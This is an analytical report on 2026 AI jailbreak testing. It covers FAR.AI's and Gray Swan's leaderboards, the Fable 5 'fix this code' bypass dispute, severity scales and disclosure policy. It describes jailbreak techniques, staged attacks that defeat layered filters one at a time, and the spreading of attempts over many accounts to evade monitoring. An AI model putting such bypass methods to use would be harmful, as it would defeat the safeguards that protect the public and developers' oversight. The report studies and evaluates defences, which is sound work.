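Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack AI models for prizes. Gray Swan (2026) reports more than 23,000 people in this "Arena". The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results that opened in December 2026, draws on 19 competitions and 8.5 million conversations.

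*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes the best-documented competition, held in 2025. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying, for example, to make them leak data or carry out forbidden payments. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000, about one in 30, succeeded. The organisers then collected strong attacks into a fixed test, and nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries.

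The tracker turns what entrants discover into benchmarks that Gray Swan can run on each new model. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 5.7% of chemical and 6.2% of biological tests, and against GPT-6.2 Astra on 1.4% of chemical tests. For prompt injection, the tracker allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

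These two sets of figures are not comparable. A 1.4% success rate on one attempt could stay at 1.4% or rise to as much as about 19% after 15 attempts, depending on whether the attempts fail for the same reason. iAfrica also reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the findings. Nvidia's own model did poorly, which is some reassurance, but one poor result does not rule out subtler influence on what the benchmarks measure.

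### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The *AI Security Leaderboard* compares companies more directly, because its testers used the same pool of attacks on every model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, attacked four flagship products in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. (Fable 5 had been the subject of a separate dispute over its safeguards in June.)

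FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 frame the harmful request as something else, such as a role-play or a document with a gap to fill. The others add pressure or false authority, encode the text or turn it into a picture, or send a prepared follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

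The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on three quarters (54) of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

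| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Published cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, but 77% of them were universal in at least one domain against Grok. An attacker with that list would usually need only one or two tries. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests without a jailbreak when FAR.AI asked up to ten times. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude answered none.

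Expert attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random attacks, but succeeded more often. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of the two kinds of attack rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A simple random search may therefore be enough to show a company where its safeguards are weakest.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The figures for Grok and Gemini are averages:

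average cost = money spent attacking the model / universal jailbreaks found

The published numbers imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini. Dividing these totals by 63 and 18 gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include the cost of the queries but not the attacker's time or the risk of a suspended account.

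*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. This is wrong by the technical report's definition, which requires success in only one domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 jailbreaks may include many near-copies. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, runs about 100 on those that do well, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. In simplified form,

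expected cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before a success

with an increase if the successful combinations resemble one another. This gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. The order of the models stays the same, but the order of the domains does not. The launch announcement gives cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, while the second estimate makes it the most expensive of the four, at $206.

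Neither method can produce an estimate for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, since dividing by zero successes gives no answer. FAR.AI instead asked how common universal jailbreaks could be if 1,000 random attacks had missed them all. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance of missing every time is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1000

With 95% confidence, at most about three in 1,000 combinations work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 330 or so to find one. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost $14,200, or about $43 per combination. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the true cost could be far higher, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak.

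The bound is on the average cost, so some attackers will succeed for less. Someone whose expected cost is $14,200 has about a 26% chance of succeeding within the first $4,250. More importantly, the bound applies only to random searches of this pool, and a person with a new technique might succeed in an afternoon.

FAR.AI gives the same bound of $14,200 for an attacker who first screens each combination on eight requests and for one who runs 103 requests on every combination. Where nearly every combination fails the screen, the screening attacker should pay only about a thirteenth as much, and FAR.AI does not explain in its technical report why the two bounds are the same. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, it should be compared with that attacker's costs against the other two models, which are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

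The data therefore don't establish FAR.AI's claim of a gap of more than a hundredfold, though the real gap may well exceed 100. The counts are a sounder basis for comparison. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of random attacks on Grok, 1.8% on Gemini, and at most about 0.3% on the two models that withstood the attacks. This search therefore found them at least 20 times as often against Grok, and at least six times as often against Gemini, as against the other two.

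The automated judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, which adds another uncertainty. If it missed a third for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the expert attacks did produce ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the random search finding no universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 or Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

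### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get it to give usable help in any of the five domains. FAR.AI argues that companies can comply by copying defences that competitors have already described and deployed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have so far shown no sign of failing it.

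FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum, not as proof of security. It left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running such searches for so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. The leaderboard is thus a very large static test, and failing it is much stronger evidence about a model's security than passing it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds that attackers blocked by one company can try another, so the weakest available model matters most.

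A more serious omission is that the leaderboard includes no harmless requests. Claude Fable 5 blocked all of the undisguised harmful requests before the model wrote anything, which is impressive, but a company choosing a product would also want to know how often it blocks harmless ones, such as a chemistry teacher's questions.

FAR.AI also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. Its judge checked for specific, relevant instructions, which can still be wrong. FAR.AI cites research suggesting that jailbroken frontier models keep most of their abilities, but it has not shown this for these answers. It plans to measure ability in later versions.

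Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to treating the results as a full assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not comment when a journalist asked.

Shah's objection is partly fair, and the industry has since begun work on a common scale of severity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. FAR.AI measured something close to the range of tasks and the ease of discovery, but not the attacker's gain,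 which the draft treats as the most important criterion. But a company that says jailbreaks of its models are mild should publish the evidence, and Shah's reply included none.

FAR.AI tests models for AI developers before release, so it may work with some of the companies it ranks, which would be a conflict of interest. It sent the ranked companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses, and it offers that version to governments and established security researchers on request. These recipients could repeat the tests, but only while the companies still offer the same models.

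The July ranking is out of date because companies have released several newer models. Newer models are not always better defended. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the jailbreak resistance of its GPT-6.2 models had regressed, and that it had responded by adjusting what they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Zvi judges that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

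### Do the layers fail independently?

Companies defend the use of several layers with an argument from aviation: a plane can land safely after losing one engine. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If the same attacks fool all three layers, the share is 10%, no better than with one layer. Real systems presumably fall in between.

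The filter tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the filter and the model fail independently against ready-made attacks. Without a filter, attacks disguised as code succeeded 57% of the time against one model. The filter let 72% of these attacks through. If the failures were independent, 41% of the attacks would succeed with the filter in place, and the measured rate was 48%. For attacks disguised as logic against the other model, the expected rate was 36% and the measured rate was 31%. Each test used 100 prompts, so both gaps could be due to chance, and the results are roughly consistent with independence.

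Attackers who adapt to a system's safeguards can do much better than those who use existing attacks. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, AISI and elsewhere built their own system with an input filter, a model and an output filter. For especially dangerous requests, the filters reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0%, but a staged attack that dealt with the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of requests. When the researchers developed the attack on a different system and then transferred it, it still succeeded on 33%.

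A staged attack, which works on each layer of safeguards separately, takes far fewer tries than beating every layer at once. Suppose a random attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers. Getting past all three in the same attempt would take a million tries on average, while a staged attack would take about 100 per layer, or 300 in all. This works only if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, so companies can make it harder by giving the same refusal whatever the cause.

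At least some commercial products reveal when the company's software rejects a request before the model writes anything. FAR.AI counted these rejections in the *AI Security Leaderboard*. The table gives the share of FAR.AI's more technical harmful requests that were rejected this way when sent without a jailbreak.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
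| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |

For Gemini and Grok, biology is the only domain in which this early block stopped most requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that the early block prevented universal jailbreaks in biology, although the judge's misses there may partly explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, rejected few requests about chemistry or explosives at this stage and still withstood every attack, so its later layers must have stopped the attacks in those domains.

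Layers of defence are more likely to fail separately if they check different things. Two text filters trained on similar examples will probably miss the same disguised requests, and neither can read an image. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer Anthropic system that combines text filters with probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. They found that the combination was more robust and needed less compute than text filters alone, and that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These are the developer's own measurements, though they include more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

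Account monitoring differs most from the other layers because it can detect the hundreds of failed attempts that come before a successful one. An attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts. None of the published tests by AISI, Anthropic, Gray Swan or FAR.AI measures how soon a company would notice.

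## What happens when an outside finding contradicts a developer's claim?

AI companies, governments and outside testers have no agreed way to settle such a conflict. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, in June 2026, the US government forced the model off the market because researchers at Amazon had got past some of those safeguards. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an extra filter, but it is unclear from the parties' public statements whether the researchers had found anything dangerous.

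### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products that use the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend important software. In its launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. It kept those abilities from Fable 5's users mainly with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and warned that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

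Much of the evidence for the safeguards came from outsiders Anthropic had invited. A bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams found none that worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. An unnamed partner sent harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic added that probably nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks altogether, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

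AISI may have got further than this wording suggests. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, as reported in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent work within days. Both descriptions can be true if the jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but the announcement's description is much more reassuring.

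The first public challenge came almost at once, when a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which did not affect the separate classifiers. Anthropic said a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Most researchers use a looser definition, which counts any answer the safeguards should have prevented. Much of the later argument with the government arose from this difference.

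### The export order

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people on the various sides. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in its first week when they found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes it an unlikely source of hostile claims about the company. But Fortune (2026) reported the following Monday that it was unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic.

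Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Axios also reports that at least five other companies had called officials by then, but nobody has said what those companies had found.

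The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and US export rules also apply to foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

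### "Fix this code"

The fullest description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws, along with new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it produced repairs when they then asked it to "fix this code". The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps.

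Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing the model's ability to do so would make it worse at defence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes the same work in slightly different terms. It says the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. This may be the same code that Moussouris calls a test script, since a common way to test a security repair is to check whether an attack on the flaw still works. A defender and an attacker could both want that script, so it is a hard case for any classifier.

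Anthropic calls the bypass minor. It divides the requests its classifiers block into clearly harmful ones, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of probably harmless ones blocked as a precaution. In its view, the jailbreaks reported so far had reached only the safety margin or, at worst, some of the ambiguous requests.

A more detailed list that Anthropic published after the model's return mostly supports this. It counts fixing simple or already known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it puts developing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, and the one exploit demonstration seems to belong in that category. The list would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had published it before the dispute.

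### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

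Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department. He said no other agencies had reviewed the order and none had needed to.

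Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with Kessler's testimony, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But the statement is Anthropic's summary of its regulator's opinion at the end of a negotiation, and it includes no test results.

Other motives may have played a part. The Trump administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a quarrel over military contracts. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns were really behind the order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

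### Could weaker models have done it?

Anthropic's best argument is that when it tested less capable models on the flaws in the Amazon report, several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If the results are right, these particular answers gave an attacker nothing he could not have got from a cheaper model.

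The comparison does not show what the same trick would produce on harder programs. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which is sensible for a test because they could check the answers, but an attacker would paste in software whose flaws nobody has found yet.

A tester could collect 100 difficult flaws, of which Mythos 5 finds 60 and Opus 4.8 finds 10, then give Fable 5 the same programs and ask it to "fix this code". If Fable 5 repairs 12 of the flaws, the classifiers are still blocking nearly all of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 and Anthropic is right, but if it repairs 55, Sacks is right. No published account describes such a test, although Moussouris says the Amazon researchers had access to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus.

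Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. This is true of the answers in the report, but those answers don't support the claim if it is meant to cover the technique in general.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the danger depends on what the model can do, so a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards matters more than a large gap in a weak model's. That is a reasonable ground for investigating, but a weaker one for a ban with 90 minutes' notice, because officials could have run the comparison first.

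### Does a narrow bypass refute a claim about universal ones?

It does not, as a matter of logic. Let t stand for a technique and r for a task that the safeguards should prevent. The two kinds of jailbreak are

universal: there is one t that works for most r

narrow: there is one t that works for some r

A jailbreak that works only on certain requests does not contradict a claim that no universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic made a weaker claim, that testers had found no universal jailbreak in a certain number of hours. That would remain true even if somebody found one the next day. In July FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 ready-made attacks, though by then Fable 5 had its new filter.

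An attacker can get past all of a model's safeguards without a universal jailbreak. Suppose the safeguards cover 50 tasks, and 50 different tricks each unlock one of them. An attacker who knows all 50 tricks can do every task. Anthropic answers that narrow jailbreaks limit the attacker, which is true to some extent, since 50 tricks take more work to find than one. How much more depends on how easily people find and share them, and the "fix this code" trick was not hard to find.

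Anthropic also made a broader claim in the announcement, that the model was "safe for general use". Carlini and colleagues considered this sort of statement too vague to refute, and it is also the one a government or customer is likely to remember. If Anthropic had published its list of blocked and permitted tasks at launch, with the failure rate it would accept for each, the Amazon researchers could have said which limit they had breached. Without that list, each side could choose which claim to argue about.

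### The new filter and its cost

The Commerce Department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5's return depended partly on a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and what occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

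This figure covers only the attack the filter was built to stop. CAISI's tests of the new safeguards may have included reworded requests, but Anthropic doesn't specify this in its one-sentence summary.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the first version too restrictive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

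Her two complaints are in tension. She argues that other models would find the same bugs, so the bypass gave attackers nothing, and that sending defenders to Opus 4.8 slows them down. But if Opus 4.8 is noticeably worse at repairing software, someone who tricks Fable 5 into doing repairs does gain something. Both complaints could hold if all the models can handle the easy flaws in the report and only Fable 5 can handle hard ones, but then the bypass might have mattered for the hard ones. Anthropic's defence of the bypass as harmless has the same problem.

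### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The July 2026 draft has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The axes are capability gain over the tools attackers already have, including other models; breadth across targets and kinds of attack; ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill with language models a working attack takes; and discoverability.

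If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 keeps the same four criteria and scores each from 0 to 3. Two invented jailbreaks show how the criteria work. In the first, a prompt that thousands of people have shared online gets a model to scan any website for out-of-date software, something that free scanning tools already do. In the second, a specialist spends three months on a technique that makes the model find unknown flaws in one type of office router and write working exploits for them. No other tool can do this. The technique takes many retries, and the specialist has told only the developer. The scores are judgement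 calls:

| | Shared scanning prompt | Secret router technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 0 |
| Plain total | 9 | 5 |

A plain total would rank the harmless prompt well above the dangerous router technique. The zero-gain rule prevents this by placing the prompt at CJS-0. But the rule is rather fragile, because it no longer applies if an assessor decides that the prompt saves a beginner some time and gives it 1 for capability gain. The prompt's plain total then becomes 10. Assessors can raise the router technique's level to compensate, but the July rules don't let them lower the prompt's. The drafts reduce the problem by weighting capability gain more heavily than the other criteria.

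Scores can also change while the model stays the same. If the specialist publishes the router technique, its discoverability goes from 0 to 3. If someone then packages it as a program that anybody can run, ease of weaponization rises too. If another company releases a model that finds the same router flaws for any user who asks, the capability gain falls to zero. Anthropic illustrates the last effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that exposed it in December 2021, before any tool could detect it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner finds Log4Shell.

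When the scale is applied to the "fix this code" technique, the dispute is over one number, the capability gain. The technique was easy to discover and worked on several flaws, although turning the answers into scripts took manual work. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the right measure of capability gain, the gain is zero and the other factors don't matter. If the technique also works on flaws that only Mythos can find, it could be one of the more serious jailbreaks on record.

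CNAS proposed a different set of four axes a few days before Anthropic's. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) cover roughly the same things as Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. Anthropic's draft does not record this separately, although the difference was central to the first reports about AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5.

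### Who should do the scoring?

The developer knows the model best and can compare its behaviour with and without safeguards, but the developer also has a product to sell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, write that developers grade these reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them low. The two propose letting anyone who reports a jailbreak appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

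Researchers who find jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a critical rating brings them more attention and perhaps more money. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which have the access and expertise to reproduce an attack and try it on models from several companies. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, and it has not published the evaluation it relied on.

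Capability gain is the axis that most needs an outside assessor, because the score depends on which test programs and comparison models are used. A developer can lower it by picking easy test programs, and a critic can raise it by comparing the jailbroken model only with old ones. An independent assessor should therefore choose the test programs and the rival models before running any tests, and publish both with the result. The assessor would not have to publish the jailbreak, but would need access to the model without its safeguards, so the developer still has to cooperate.

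### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Amazon could reach Anthropic, the White House and the Treasury within days. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts, and their options depend on the company and the subject.

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred members from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". It is unclear whether members may warn a rival developer if they find that the same jailbreak works on its model.

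Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, though they are not paid. They can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on the company after the export order. This is plausible, since the risks from biological weapons are hardly smaller than those from cyberattacks.

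Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had programmes for reporting security flaws, they excluded jailbreaks. Google has said that jailbreaks need long-term work and are better reported through its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe there, but they cannot explain the jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

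Some of this silence may be deliberate. Legal scholars have warned that a company that records a danger in its model gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence, so its lawyers may prefer that it keep no record.

Software security dealt with a similar problem decades ago through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor, keeps quiet for an agreed period, usually a few months, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to all affected vendors and helped arrange the timing of publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI. In July 2026 a group of US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process, though it works only if developers respond.

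The analogy with software bugs has limits. A vendor can often fix a bug completely, and publishing it then does much less harm. A jailbreak patch may block only one wording, and a published method may still work on other models. That is a reason for longer embargoes and for withholding exact prompts, but not for permanent silence about whether a product failed. Gleave also has an interest here because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and would probably have a role in any such system.

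### Safe harbour

Researchers usually break a developer's terms of service when they look for jailbreaks. The company may close their accounts, which can end a project halfway through. Laws against computer intrusion are also a concern, because legislators wrote them long before anyone attacked a system through conversation. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, reported in September that a reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act was under consideration.

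Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers to make a legal promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection without choosing its own critics, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies.

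A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues went beyond protection and called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is similar to that shared system, so the idea has been around for some time but is still not normal practice.

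A tester whose account is exempt from suspension cannot find out how well the company's account monitoring works. The company could instead suspend testers' accounts as usual and restore them promptly once the trusted body has vouched for the testers. It would then also learn how long each tester had gone unnoticed.

### Voluntary access and legal duties

A safe harbour helps people who test a public product, but testing before release still needs the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw. AISI tested Mythos 5, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, by Ticong, reports that AISI did not get the same access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful about what they find, even if nobody asks them to be.

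The launch of Fable 5 shows how much a reader has to take on trust. Anthropic chose the outside testers, summarised their results and left one tester unnamed. It also chose Moussouris, the outside expert who read the Amazon report. There is little reason to doubt her sincerity, since she has a strong reputation and criticised the Commerce Department's order even though she sits on one of the department's advisory committees. But hers was the only outside reading of the report that the public heard, and Anthropic was a party to the dispute.

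Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and help from its own staff. The US framework is also voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't take part. That threat may well persuade companies to participate, but it gives outside researchers no rights.

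Legal requirements for independent audits would be firmer, and Illinois's SB 315 is an early example. Their value depends on who selects and pays the auditor, whether the auditor can publish, and above all what the auditor has to do. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own safety plan might have passed Fable 5 without difficulty, since Anthropic had a plan, had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, and had brought in outside testers. Somebody had to attack the model to find out that "fix this code" worked where "review the code for security issues" did not.

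## What evidence could support a positive claim of robustness?

Developers can support a positive claim with three kinds of evidence. Failed attacks let them estimate an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed. A mathematical certificate proves that no attack in a precisely defined set can succeed. A restriction built into the system's design can rule out some kinds of harm even if an attacker fools the model completely. None of these covers every attack that real adversaries can use, so a claim has to describe what its evidence covers.

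### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n independent attempts on a defence and every one fails. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes a clean run just 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failed attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that attempts of this kind succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. FAR.AI used the same calculation to get its limit of three combinations in 1,000.

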